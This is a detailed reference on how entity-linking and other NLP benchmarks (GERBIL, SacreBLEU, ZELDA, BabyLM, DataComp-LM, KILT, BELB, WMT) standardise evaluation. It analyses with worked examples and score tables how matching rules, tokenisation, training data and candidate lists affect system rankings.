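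A scorer can compare mention positions using strong or weak matching. Strong matching requires the same start and length, while weak matching accepts any overlap if the entity is right. If the gold mention is "President Barack Obama" and the system marks only "Barack Obama" but links it to the right entity, the answer is right under weak matching and wrong under strong matching.

Under strong matching, a name marked too short counts as two errors, a false link for the short span and a missed mention for the full name. Suppose a text has ten mentions and a system finds the right entity for all of them but marks two of the names too short. Its F1 is 80% under strong matching and 100% under weak matching. A system that skips those two names but links the other eight correctly scores higher under strong matching, at 88.9%.

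Comparing identifiers is harder, since one system may answer with a Wikipedia page and another with an entry in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. GERBIL collects every address connected to each answer by redirects or "same as" links, and checks whether those addresses still exist. Two answers match if their sets of addresses overlap, or if neither set contains an entry in a recognised knowledge base. This also repairs many outdated page titles. But the method depends on correct links, and Röder and colleagues found that one faulty link to a New York Times database made Japan and Armenia the same entity.

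GERBIL's "InKB" measure counts a link if either the gold answer or the system's answer is in the knowledge base. Unlike the in-KB score in the ten-mention example at the start of this reference, it therefore treats wrongly linking the reporter in the byline to another person as an error. GERBIL also offers a measure restricted to mentions with a gold entry, but only for disambiguation.

Two GERBIL scores are comparable only if the users chose the same task, matching rule and measure. Developers still choose their own training data, entity vocabulary and candidate lists. GERBIL also uses the gold annotations unchanged, so a system that links "England" in "England manager" to the team is still marked wrong.

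Someone also has to write the software that connects a system to the platform. This software splits the text into tokens, a step that changed scores by up to 20 points in the tests by Ong and colleagues. GERBIL sends running text, but KnowBert, E-BERT and Feng's system read files in which the text is already split. Presumably these models had been trained on text in which "Syria" and the full stop after it were separate, and did badly when the two were joined. Ong and colleagues also had to cut long articles into pieces and convert the answers back into the character positions that GERBIL expects. Careless mistakes in this software could make a good method look useless, and readers couldn't tell the cause from the score.

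### The same problem in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have had similar trouble with their main metric, BLEU. It measures how many of a translation's short word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalises translations that are too short. The result depends on what counts as a word. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, took the output of one system and changed only the processing of the text before scoring. These are the scores for German to English:

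| Processing | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| A common tokeniser | 31.2 |
| The same, with hyphenated compounds split | 31.7 |
| The official script of the annual translation conference | 33.0 |
| The official script, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 |

The first three rows score identical translations but differ by up to 1.8 points, more than many new methods gain. A mistake of this kind in one of Post's earlier research workflows changed the scores by half a point. Papers often omit the details that would reveal such differences. Post examined seven influential papers and could not clearly determine the processing in four of them. Even the test set could vary, because a popular English–German set from 2014 exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

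Post's solution was a program called SacreBLEU. It takes the translations as ordinary text, splits them into words itself and downloads the reference translations, so researchers never have to process the references. It also prints a short line that records the test set, settings and program version, which authors can copy into their papers.

SacreBLEU, which *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls the gold standard for published scores, was not enough to make those scores comparable. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that authors still copied BLEU scores from earlier papers and compared them with their own without knowing how the earlier text had been tokenised. Some compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs, and many left out the line that records SacreBLEU's settings.

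## How ZELDA fixes training data, entities and candidates

ZELDA standardises what a system is given before it produces answers, whereas GERBIL and SacreBLEU standardise what happens afterwards. Milich and Akbik released ZELDA in 2023 as a package for entity disambiguation, with one training set, one entity vocabulary, one collection of candidate lists and nine test sets. If two systems use the whole package, a difference in their scores cannot come from their Wikipedia data, entity vocabulary or candidate lists.

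### What the package contains

The training set has 95,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia of December 2019, averaging 527 tokens each. They contain 2.6 million labelled mentions of about 822,000 entities. This is small for the field, since ReFinED trained on roughly 100 million mentions. Milich and Akbik kept the set small so that other groups could feasibly try many settings.

ZELDA uses whole paragraphs because they give a name its natural context, unlike a fixed-length window around it. Taking random paragraphs from many articles also gives more varied text than taking fewer complete articles. A paragraph has 27 labelled mentions on average, so systems like LUKE, which use one answer to help with the next, can train on the data too. They could not train on BLINK's public training data, which has only one labelled mention per snippet.

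The candidate lists combine alternative names from Wikidata with link counts from Wikipedia and a corpus of other web pages. Milich and Akbik added versions of each name in lower case and without spaces, which presumably helps with hashtags. They then removed every candidate outside the vocabulary. Each entity also comes with the opening paragraph of its Wikipedia article as a description.

The nine test sets come from what Milich and Akbik count as eight existing datasets, all freely available.

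| Test set | Texts | Mentions | Mentions per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDA-B | 231 news articles | 4,485 | 19.4 |
| WNED-CWEB | 320 web pages | 11,116 | 34.7 |
| WNED-WIKI | 318 Wikipedia articles | 6,747 | 21.2 |
| Tweets | 500 | 860 | 1.7 |
| Reddit posts | 377 | 705 | 1.9 |
| Reddit comments | 360 | 638 | 1.8 |
| Popular entities | 904 short texts | 904 | 1.0 |
| Overshadowed entities | 904 short texts | 904 | 1.0 |
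| Rare entities | 902 short texts | 902 | 1.0 |

The Reddit sets contain only the links on which all three annotators agreed, so they probably leave out the hardest cases. The last three sets come from the ShadowLinks collection, which groups names by whether the right entry is the most popular one with that name, a less popular one or a generally rare one.

The baseline that always picks a name's most frequent meaning gets only 41.3% right on the set of popular entities, even though that meaning should always be the right answer there. The gold entity is missing from the candidate list for 27% of these mentions, and for many others a different entity evidently has the highest link count in ZELDA.

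### Choosing the training paragraphs

Milich and Akbik started with all gold entities in the nine test sets and looked for at least ten training examples of each. The procedure works like this:

1. Draw a random paragraph from Wikipedia.
2. Keep it if it links to at least one test entity that still has fewer than ten examples. Otherwise discard it.
3. For a paragraph that stays, add one to the count of every entity it links to. A test entity that reaches ten comes off the list of entities to look for.
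4. Repeat until that list is empty.

Suppose there are only three test entities (the football teams of Japan and Uzbekistan, and the city of Al-Ain), the threshold is two instead of ten, and Wikipedia consists of six invented paragraphs.

| Paragraph drawn | Links to | Kept? | Japan's team | Uzbekistan's team | Al-Ain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | Japan (the country), Tokyo Bay | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
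| 1992 Asian Cup | the teams of Japan and Saudi Arabia | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1996 Asian Cup | the teams of Japan, Uzbekistan and Syria | yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Football in Japan | Japan's team, the Japanese league | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011 Asian Cup | the teams of Japan, Uzbekistan and Qatar | yes | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Oases of Abu Dhabi | Al-Ain, Abu Dhabi | yes | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The paragraph on football in Japan is left out because Japan's team already has the two examples it needs. The team still ends up with three, because a later paragraph, chosen for another team that needed an example, also mentions it. Al-Ain still has only one example because there are no more paragraphs about it. The published pseudocode would loop forever at this point, but Milich and Akbik write that they took as many examples of rare entities as they could find.

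The vocabulary is everything the kept paragraphs link to. Here that includes the teams of Saudi Arabia, Syria and Qatar, but not the country Japan. A system trained on this toy set could hardly get "Japan" wrong in a football report, because the most likely wrong answer, the country, is missing.

The country is common enough to be in the real vocabulary, but many less prominent namesakes must be missing. ZELDA's vocabulary covers about one in seven pages of the English Wikipedia. The nine test sets have at most 15,647 different gold entities between them, less than 2% of the vocabulary, and the rest were included because they shared a paragraph with a gold entity. Limiting systems to this vocabulary is a much milder form of the restriction that raised VERBALIZED's scores when it could choose only among a test set's own gold entities.

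Milich and Akbik used the correct answers in the test sets, but not the test texts, to choose the training paragraphs. The average entity in the vocabulary has about three training examples, while a test entity has at least ten if Wikipedia contains that many. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *LELA*, point out that every test entity occurs in the training data, which favours systems that memorise entities. When a system links names in new news articles, some of the entities may not occur in its training data.

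Every system trained on ZELDA gets this advantage, so it raises all the scores and should distort a comparison less. But it may not help all systems equally. Ten examples of an entity help a system that learns each entity from examples more than they help a system that reads a description of the entity.

### Three systems on the same data

Milich and Akbik trained Févry's system, LUKE and GENRE on the new data. They had to rewrite Févry's system because its developers had not released the code. To make the systems more alike, they built Févry's system and LUKE on the smaller version of BERT, and GENRE on the smaller version of BART. LUKE and GENRE therefore had weaker base models than the large ones they had originally used, while Févry's system had a stronger one than its original small network, which had no pretraining.

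All three systems in this table use ZELDA's candidate lists.

| Test set | Févry's system | LUKE | GENRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDA-B | 79.5 | 81.2 | 78.6 |
| WNED-CWEB | 70.3 | 70.3 | 73.6 |
| WNED-WIKI | 84.5 | 76.5 | 88.4 |
| Tweets | 76.9 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Reddit posts | 89.0 | 81.5 | 92.8 |
| Reddit comments | 86.5 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| Popular entities | 47.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Overshadowed entities | 31.9 | 22.5 | 37.3 |
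| Rare entities | 87.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Average | 72.7 | 71.0 | 77.2 |

The most-frequent-sense baseline averages 64.7, and the recall ceiling of the lists averages 89.1.

Févry's system and LUKE are classifiers, which score the available entities, whereas GENRE generates a title. In Milich and Akbik's results table, Févry's system averages 72.7 with candidate lists and 70.7 without them, although in their discussion they call the version without lists the best classifier.

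GENRE also does worse without lists, averaging 72.2. The same lists therefore add 5.0 points to GENRE's average but only 2.0 to that of Févry's system, widening GENRE's lead from 1.5 points to 4.5. This may be because GENRE uses lists only at prediction time, to restrict the titles it can write, while Févry's system also trains with them. Milich and Akbik suggest that other developers try using lists only at prediction time.

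Without candidate lists, Févry's system scores 43.4 on overshadowed entities and GENRE scores 38.7. Milich and Akbik think GENRE may tend to pick titles that resemble the mention, which usually belong to the most prominent entity. For example, the basketball player's page is titled "Michael Jordan" and the mathematician's is titled "Michael I. Jordan".

### Does equal training explain the new ranking?

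The best published scores on AIDA-B were 97.1 for LUKE, 96.7 for Févry's system and 93.3 for GENRE. On the ZELDA averages, the order is reversed. Milich and Akbik conclude that when the systems all get the same training signal, they compare differently than in the published results.

But ZELDA changed the tests as well as the training. On AIDA-B alone, the retrained systems rank in the same order as before, with LUKE at 81.2, Févry's system at 79.5 and GENRE at 78.6. LUKE's lead over GENRE is also similar, at 2.6 points compared with 3.1 when both had trained only on Wikipedia and used versions of the Ganea and Hofmann list.

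Equal conditions shrank the lead of Févry's system over GENRE from 3.4 points in the best published scores to 0.9 points, or about 40 mentions. Much of the original lead came from the Pershina candidate list, since Févry's system had scored slightly below GENRE with an older list.

GENRE ranks first because it outscores both competing systems on all eight of the other test sets. Six of these have fewer than two mentions per text, so LUKE has few or no other answers to use as context. The average also gives each of these small sets as much weight as AIDA-B.

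The wider choice of tests is only part of the explanation. In the published results, LUKE averaged 89.9 on five test sets other than AIDA-B, and GENRE averaged 87.8. Two of those five, WNED-WIKI and WNED-CWEB, are also part of ZELDA, where GENRE leads LUKE by 11.9 and 3.3 points. LUKE could hardly have had the higher published average if it had trailed by that much on both. The two systems' ranking on these sets has therefore very probably changed, and the new training conditions are the likely cause. Short texts cannot be the reason, since both sets have more than 20 mentions per text.

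The amount of data per entity may explain much of LUKE's decline. LUKE learns a separate representation for every entity in its vocabulary, and on ZELDA it has about three examples per entity, down from 86. Févry's system does the same but originally had only about three examples per entity. GENRE builds titles from pieces of words, so it can produce a title it has rarely seen. The smaller BERT probably lowered LUKE's score too, and nobody has separated the two effects.

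The WNED-WIKI results are consistent with this. The benchmark groups its articles by how well the most common meaning of each name predicts the correct entity. In the easiest group, LUKE gets 91.5% right and GENRE 97.1%. In the hardest, LUKE falls to 56.2% and GENRE only to 79.7%, although the candidate lists contain the correct entity for 99.6% of the mentions. With little training data, LUKE seems to depend more on the most common meaning.

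GENRE is thus the best of the three at learning from 95,000 paragraphs, but it might not be the best with a hundred times as many mentions. Milich and Akbik say they cannot be certain whether the ranking carries over to systems trained on far more data.

### What the experiment left unequal

Milich and Akbik also warn against reading too much into the ranking because they did not search for good hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training, such as how strongly each example changes the model). They mostly used default values and trained only as long as their computers allowed. They think it "possible if not likely" that the original developers would get better scores.

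The scores for LUKE suggest how much this could matter. In one version, the last of six passes over the data leaves the entity representations unchanged and hides 90% of the entities in the text instead of 30%. This version averages 71.0, compared with 67.0 without these changes. The four-point difference is more than twice the gap between LUKE and Févry's system.

The systems also used different amounts of text around each mention and very different amounts of computing. The hours below are the time for one pass over the training data multiplied by the number of graphics processors.

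| | Févry's system, with lists | LUKE | GENRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text available to the model | 400 tokens | up to 512 tokens | about 190 tokens |
| Processor hours per pass | 2.5 | 2 | 32 |
| Parameters | 274 million | 274 million | 178 million |

GENRE was given the shortest context because it is slow to train. It came first despite the shorter context and fewer parameters, but it used 16 times as much computation as LUKE. For a researcher with a fixed budget, the relevant comparison would be with a LUKE model trained for much longer or tuned with the time saved.

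Zero-shot systems such as BLINK can link a mention to an entity that never occurred in their training data. Milich and Akbik are unsure whether ZELDA is useful for evaluating such systems, because they deliberately collected training examples of the test entities.

### FusionED: adding descriptions

In 2024, FusionED became the first system to improve clearly on GENRE under ZELDA's conditions, with an average of 78.7. Wang and colleagues designed it to use the entity descriptions, which GENRE does not use. An encoder processes the text with the title and description of one candidate at a time, for up to 200 candidates. A decoder then processes all the results together and generates the title of the best match.

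FusionED's gains over GENRE are largest where several entries share a name. It scores 5.1 points higher on popular entities and 4.2 points higher on overshadowed ones. In the hardest group of WNED-WIKI articles, it gets 85.0% right against GENRE's 79.7%, while in the easiest group it is slightly behind (96.4% against 97.1%). This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation that the descriptions help, although FusionED also starts from a different language model.

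It also had somewhat more context. Milich and Akbik gave GENRE 500 characters on each side of the mention, which they estimated at roughly 190 tokens in total. Wang and colleagues wanted to match this, but they assumed four characters per token and so used 250 tokens.

ZELDA has no development set, which developers normally use to pick the best of several model versions saved during training. Wang and colleagues instead compared versions from the last 8,000 of 60,000 training steps on AIDA-B, one of the nine test sets, and kept the best. They had only a few versions to choose from, so this probably had little effect on FusionED's AIDA-B score of 80.1. But nothing in ZELDA prevents a developer from choosing among hundreds of versions in this way.

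### VERBALIZED: working without the lists

Rücker and Akbik reached 81.0 in 2025 with the standard version of VERBALIZED and 82.3 with a more elaborate one. Neither version uses a candidate list, and GENRE and Févry's system also had none in the runs that averaged 72.2 and 70.7. The standard version therefore beat them by 8.8 and 10.3 points with the same training data, the same vocabulary and no candidate lists.

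The comparison with FusionED is less controlled because FusionED picks from ZELDA's lists, which contain only 56.7% of the gold entities in the overshadowed set. FusionED scores 41.5 on that set, and VERBALIZED scores 65.3, more than a system limited to the lists could reach. On the other eight sets, FusionED averages 83.3 and the standard VERBALIZED 83.0, so VERBALIZED's overall lead comes entirely from the overshadowed set, where the lists are worst.

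VERBALIZED does not need candidate lists, which is a strength, and ZELDA's rules allow this. But ZELDA fixes the candidates only for systems that use candidate lists. Rücker and Akbik also replaced ZELDA's descriptions with shorter ones from Wikidata.

FusionED remains ahead on tweets, both Reddit sets and web pages. Rücker and Akbik say their system does worse on tweets and Reddit comments because these texts are short and the system relies on a long context. The recall ceiling is between 94% and 98.4% on the social media sets, so the candidate lists there also remove many wrong answers while excluding few correct ones.

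The more elaborate version works in several rounds. After the first round, it inserts short descriptions of the entities it is most confident about into the text, then predicts the remaining mentions again. In one tweet, it first linked "Jose Reyes" to a film director, but switched to the baseball player once it had inserted "American former professional baseball and ice hockey player" after another name. The insertions can also cause errors. In a German football report, it first linked "Dundee" correctly to the striker Sean Dundee, then switched to the Scottish club once the text contained descriptions of two other clubs.

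Rücker and Akbik found that the extra rounds corrected 357 answers and spoiled 316 over the six test sets where any answers changed, a net gain of 41 in about 24,600 mentions. On AIDA-B, the elaborate version gets 87.1% right in its first round, compared with 82.6% for the standard version, and later rounds raise the elaborate version's score only to 87.9%. Most of the improvement there must therefore come from training on texts with inserted descriptions, not from repeated prediction. Rücker and Akbik recommend the standard version because the gains are inconsistent and the elaborate version takes more resources to train and run.

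Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, reproduced the published scores to within 0.03 points on average using the released version of the elaborate model. They also raised the ZELDA average to 88.5 by having a large language model choose among the entries that VERBALIZED retrieves.

### What the design experiments isolate

VERBALIZED differs from its competitors in many ways, so one cannot tell from its ZELDA score alone which design choices matter. Rücker and Akbik tested these choices one at a time, keeping the BERT model, the vocabulary and the rest of the design the same. They trained on the small AIDA training set in all but one experiment to save computing time. The scores are averages over ZELDA's test sets and over three training runs.

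| Design choice | Weaker option | Score | Stronger option | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text describing an entry | title only | 63.7 | title, description and categories | 65.0 |
| How to represent a name | average of its tokens | 64.5 | first and last token | 66.3 |
| Training objective | triplet loss | 64.5 | cross-entropy | 65.8 |
| Similarity measure | cosine | 50.7 | Euclidean distance | 64.5 |
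| Wrong answers in training | entities of other mentions in the batch | 54.4 | the most similar entries | 64.5 |
| Refreshing stored entries (trained on ZELDA) | once per pass | 76.2 | frequently | 82.3 |

Triplet loss trains the system to place the right entry closer to the mention than a wrong one by a set margin. Cross-entropy trains it to give the right entry a high probability among several entries. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, while Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths.

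Training VERBALIZED with the most similar entries as wrong answers adds ten points, while changing how entries are described makes little difference. Févry and colleagues found that random wrong answers worked best when their system had no candidate list, but they tested a different kind of similar entry. They took theirs from lists of entities that share a name, whereas VERBALIZED searches its whole vocabulary for the entries it currently confuses with the right one.

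The result for cosine similarity is harder to generalise. The margin in triplet loss has to suit the similarity measure, and Rücker and Akbik did not test different margins, so cosine similarity might do much better with tuning. They also caution that the best choices on AIDA's roughly 18,000 training mentions may not be the best on ZELDA's 2.6 million.

The last row shows the effect of how often stored representations are refreshed, a detail that many papers would leave to an appendix. Computing new representations of all 821,402 entries after every training step would take far too long, so VERBALIZED stores them and searches the stored copies for similar wrong answers. These copies become outdated as the model learns. Refreshing all of them after every 160,000 mentions, and those in use immediately, raises the score by 6.1 points compared with refreshing once per pass through the training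 data. (The higher score exceeds the standard version's 81.0 in the main results, so the settings must have differed in other ways too.) With the slower schedule, the system would have ranked below GENRE, which scored 77.2. An outside group that retrained it with a plausible but unsuitable setting could easily have concluded that the method was worse.

Rücker and Akbik ran the first stage of BLINK, which works much like VERBALIZED, as a complete system on ZELDA's test sets. It averaged 76.6 with its original training on 9 million Wikipedia examples and 68.0 when they retrained it on ZELDA. VERBALIZED scores 13 points higher than the retrained version on the same data. But BLINK's public code appears to leave out the search for similar wrong answers that Wu and colleagues described, and Rücker and Akbik were unable to tune the settings. That search added ten points in their own system, so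 its absence could explain much of the gap. The complete original BLINK, with its second stage and larger training set, averages 83.2, slightly more than the best version of VERBALIZED.

Rücker and Akbik ran another controlled test with BLINK, training its first stage twice on AIDA with different descriptions of the entries. Short Wikidata descriptions gave an average of 55.6, and the Wikipedia paragraphs that BLINK normally uses gave 51.3. The short descriptions scored 26.5 points higher on Reddit posts, but 17.0 lower on overshadowed entities and 13.2 lower on popular ones. They present the result as evidence for concise descriptions, but the longer text was clearly better on the two sets where similar names cause the most trouble.

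## What other standardised benchmarks hold fixed

ZELDA fixes the training data so that researchers can compare methods. Some other benchmarks fix the model and compare training sets, and others fix little beyond the test and its scoring. Some organisers run a restricted and an unrestricted competition side by side.

| What the organisers fix | What varies | Question | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
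| Training data, or its amount | the method | Which method learns most from this much data? | ZELDA, BabyLM |
| Model and training procedure | the training data | Which training set gives the better model? | DataComp-LM |
| Test and scoring, sometimes the knowledge base | everything else | Which complete system does best on this test? | GERBIL, KILT, BELB |
| Two sets of rules for one test | the method in one track, nearly everything in the other | Who does best within the limits, and how much do systems gain without them? | WMT |

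BabyLM and DataComp-LM are benchmarks for training language models, and WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation.

### A limited amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge started in 2023 as a competition to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text, as Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*.

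*Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set out three tracks for the challenge's first round. In two, all participants trained on the same text, with 10 million words in one track and 100 million in the other. The third limited only the amount of text, so participants could choose their own text and add other kinds of data. All models were evaluated on the same tests, which included grammar and language understanding. The round drew more than 30 submissions.

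*[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) drops the third track for the second round but lets participants in the other two build their own datasets within the word limit. This weakens the control, because a model may now win through a better method or better text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a new track with images, also limited to 100 million words.

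Limiting the amount of text does not limit how many times a model is trained on it, which also differed between Broscheit's two training runs. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) gives the BabyLM limit as 10 passes, so a model in the smallest track processes at most 100 million words. BabyLM does not limit computation, so a model with ten times as many parameters can do roughly ten times as much of it on the same words. The benchmark therefore rewards efficient use of text but not of computation, which suits the study of language learning better than it suits a research group with one graphics processor.

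The 2025 round had separate rankings for ordinary language tasks and for resemblance to human behaviour. AMLM hard decay, by Edman and Fraser, won the language-task ranking in the 10-million-word track. It learns by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changes during training.

The challenge has since added more tracks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) mentions a multilingual track and one in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. The larger model was presumably trained on far more words than a child hears, so the word limit in that track covers only part of the text that contributes to the result.

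### One model for many datasets

Researchers who propose a better training set usually test it with their own model, training settings and computing budget, so a higher score may not be due to the data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reverses ZELDA's design by having participants build competing datasets and train the same model on them.

A participant chooses one of five scales. In the filtering track, the participant selects text from a pool that Li and colleagues drew from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the mixing track, the participant may add text from elsewhere. The supplied code trains a model on the chosen text, using the same architecture and settings for everyone at that scale, and tests it on 53 tasks.

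| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Pool to select from (tokens) | Hours on one H100 processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion | 240 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion | 740 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion | 3,700 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion | 7,300 |

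The number of training tokens is 20 times the number of parameters, except at the last scale, where it is 40 times. Li and colleagues estimate the computation as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations at the smallest scale. Fixing the parameters and tokens therefore also fixes the computation, which BabyLM does not fix. The pools are large enough for a participant to discard 98% of the text without having to repeat any.

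Holding the model fixed let Li and colleagues compare four existing datasets fairly. RefinedWeb, which contains only filtered web pages, beat RedPajama and Dolma, which add sources such as Wikipedia. However, RedPajama and Dolma had also used weaker software for extracting text from web pages, and a further experiment found that better extraction raised the average score on 22 core tasks by at least 2.5 points. RefinedWeb's higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that good filtering matters more than good sources. Even with the model fixed, the effects of filtering, sources and extraction need to be tested separately.

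The choice of filter had a larger effect. Near the largest scale, scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the filtering model. The best filter was a simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words.

The dataset that works best for a small model might not work best for a large one. To check this, Li and colleagues ran ten methods at several scales and correlated the results with those at 7B-1x. The correlation was 0.84 for the smallest scale, 0.96 for the next and 0.98 for the third. Small experiments are therefore a good guide to large differences between methods, but at 0.84, two methods with similar scores could easily rank in the opposite order at 7B-1x. The check also did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters.

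The paper's best-known result comes from outside the controlled setup. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their best data, and it scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much computation. The two models also differ in training procedure, and Meta has not published its training set, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The evidence that filtering itself helps comes from the controlled runs.

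Li and colleagues did not remove test questions from the pool, but they supply tools for finding overlaps and ask participants to report them. An updated version of the paper lists WebOrganizer, Nemotron-CC and Olmo 2 as later projects that build on the benchmark or its filtering methods.

### One Wikipedia for five tasks

Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) built *KILT* for tasks that require looking things up. It combines 11 datasets for fact checking, question answering, dialogue, entity linking and slot filling (finding a missing fact, such as where Albert Einstein studied). The original datasets relied on different copies of Wikipedia. A team testing one system on all of them had to process each copy, and could not tell whether a difference in results came from the task or the copy.

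KILT uses a single copy from 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles. Petroni and colleagues moved the older datasets to it in four steps:

1. Find the page that holds the evidence for an answer, following redirects if its title has changed.
2. Search the page for the passage most similar to the original evidence, using BLEU as the measure of similarity.
3. Replace the original evidence with this passage.
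4. Drop the answer from the development and test sets if the similarity is below 0.5.

The last step removed 18% of the development and test data on average, so KILT scores are not comparable with scores on the original datasets. The remaining questions are probably more often about facts that Wikipedia's editors had not changed. Entity linking needed only the first step, because the answer is a whole page.

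KILT fixes the knowledge source but not the training data. For entity linking, it offers the AIDA training articles and 9 million Wikipedia examples, which developers may use or ignore. The results are hard to interpret, as three of the systems that Petroni and colleagues tested show. Two of them, BART and T5, are general language models that write out the title of the right page, as GENRE does.

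| System | AIDA-B | WNED-WIKI | WNED-CWEB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLINK | 81.5 | 80.2 | 68.8 |
| BART (large) | 77.6 | 45.9 | 49.2 |
| T5 (base) | 74.1 | 47.1 | 49.3 |

BART is only four points behind BLINK on AIDA-B but 34 points behind on WNED-WIKI. KILT has training articles for AIDA but none for WNED-WIKI. GENRE, which is built on BART and also writes titles, scored 88.4 on WNED-WIKI after training on ZELDA's Wikipedia paragraphs, with the help of candidate lists. BART's low score is therefore more likely to come from its training or the missing lists than from writing titles.

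The test answers are hidden, and participants upload their predictions to a server. KILT also has the separate development sets that ZELDA lacks. (Hiding the answers does little for AIDA-B, whose annotations had been in circulation for years.)

Petroni and colleagues added a stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the system also ranks the right evidence pages first. This reverses the order of two systems on fact checking. BART with a separate search component gets 86.7% of the verdicts right, and RAG, which trains search and writing together, gets 86.3%. On the stricter score, RAG gets 53.5% and the BART system gets 47.7%.

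### A shared setup for biomedical names

Garda, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2023) created *BELB* because published scores in biomedical entity linking are hard to compare. In their example, MedWiki scores 74.6 on MedMentions and KRISSBERT scores 70.6, but MedWiki had more training documents, so its higher score may not come from a better design.

BELB puts 11 collections of text and seven knowledge bases into one format. The knowledge bases range from 13,188 diseases to more than a billion genetic variants. Garda and colleagues also corrected outdated answers. For example, annotators had linked the gene name "MDS1" to entry 4197 in a gene catalogue, which later replaced that entry with 2122. Without such corrections, a perfect system would be marked wrong on 4.6% of the mentions in one collection of chemical names.

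The benchmark does not fix the training data or the model, but Garda and colleagues held more fixed in their own comparison. They trained three neural systems on the training part of each collection, without additional training on the knowledge bases, and compared them with systems that rely largely on hand-written rules for one type of entity. The table gives the percentage of mentions linked correctly.

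| Type of entity | Specialised system | BioSyn | GenBioEL | arboEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseases | 94 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
| Chemicals | 72 | 72 | 81 | 77 |
| Cell lines | 82 | 82 | 96 | 95 |
| Species | 97 | 91 | 85 | 76 |
| Genes | 82 | out of memory | 17 | 30 |
| Mixed concepts (MedMentions) | 58 | out of memory | 57 | 69 |

Researchers had tested neural systems mainly on MedMentions, where arboEL is well ahead. On genes it is 52 points behind the specialised system. (For cell lines, Garda and colleagues found no specialised linker and used approximate string matching.)

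The gene scores are low because the same gene name often belongs to several species, and GenBioEL outputs a name, not an entry. If a name fits both a human and a rat gene, the scoring program picks one at random. On one of the two gene collections, GenBioEL scores 21% under this rule. It scores 86%, one point below the specialised system, under a lenient rule that accepts the answer if any entry with that name is right. GenBioEL evidently gets the gene right but cannot determine the species. The lenient score would mislead a biologist who needs to know whether a result concerns humans or rats.

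The comparison also favours the specialised systems in two ways. Some of them find and link mentions in one step, so Garda and colleagues scored every system only on the mentions that the specialised one had found. In one gene collection, these were 73% of all mentions, and names that are easy to find are often easy to link. They also ran the neural systems with default settings because tuning would have taken too many resources. Neither advantage is likely to explain the 50-point gap on genes, but the seven-point gap between the specialised system and arboEL on diseases is less reliable.

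Later studies have kept BELB and added their own controls. *BELHD* (2024) trains all the systems it compares from scratch on BELB's texts, without extra training on a particular knowledge base. *BELXTR* (2026) also compares with PubTator3, a collection of ready-made biomedical tools, and for this comparison it trains on the texts listed for PubTator3's own models.

### Restricted and unrestricted tracks

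The organisers of WMT's translation tasks let participants choose between a constrained and an unconstrained track, but the meaning of "constrained" has changed. In *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019), a constrained system was one trained only on prescribed datasets. The organisers evaluated all systems in the same way but compared the systems in each track separately. The constrained ranking, like ZELDA's, therefore compared systems with their training data controlled. By 2024, the list of permitted resources covered pretrained models as well as training data, according to Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

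A year later the organisers stopped prescribing the data. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that constrained systems had to have at most 20 billion parameters, use openly licensed material and have published weights. The rules in WMT (2026) allow any training data that is compatible with releasing the weights. Every parameter in a combination of models counts towards the limit, so teams can't get around it by joining several small ones. Two constrained systems may now have learned from entirely different text, so the ranking no longer compares methods on equal data. It does show which small, open system translates best, which is useful to people who want to run one.

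The organisers compare constrained systems only with each other and unconstrained systems with all systems. In 2025, the 7-billion-parameter Shy-hunyuan-MT was in the top group for 10 language pairs within the constrained track. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning 14 pairs.

The track also affected whether a system got human evaluation that year. The organisers could not afford it for all 60 systems, so they first chose the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores and then filled the remaining places from both tracks. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) lists the selection. For Egyptian Arabic, the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse got human evaluation, but the 32-billion version did not, despite its better automatic score. The 2026 rules provide for human evaluation of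 all main submissions except broken ones.

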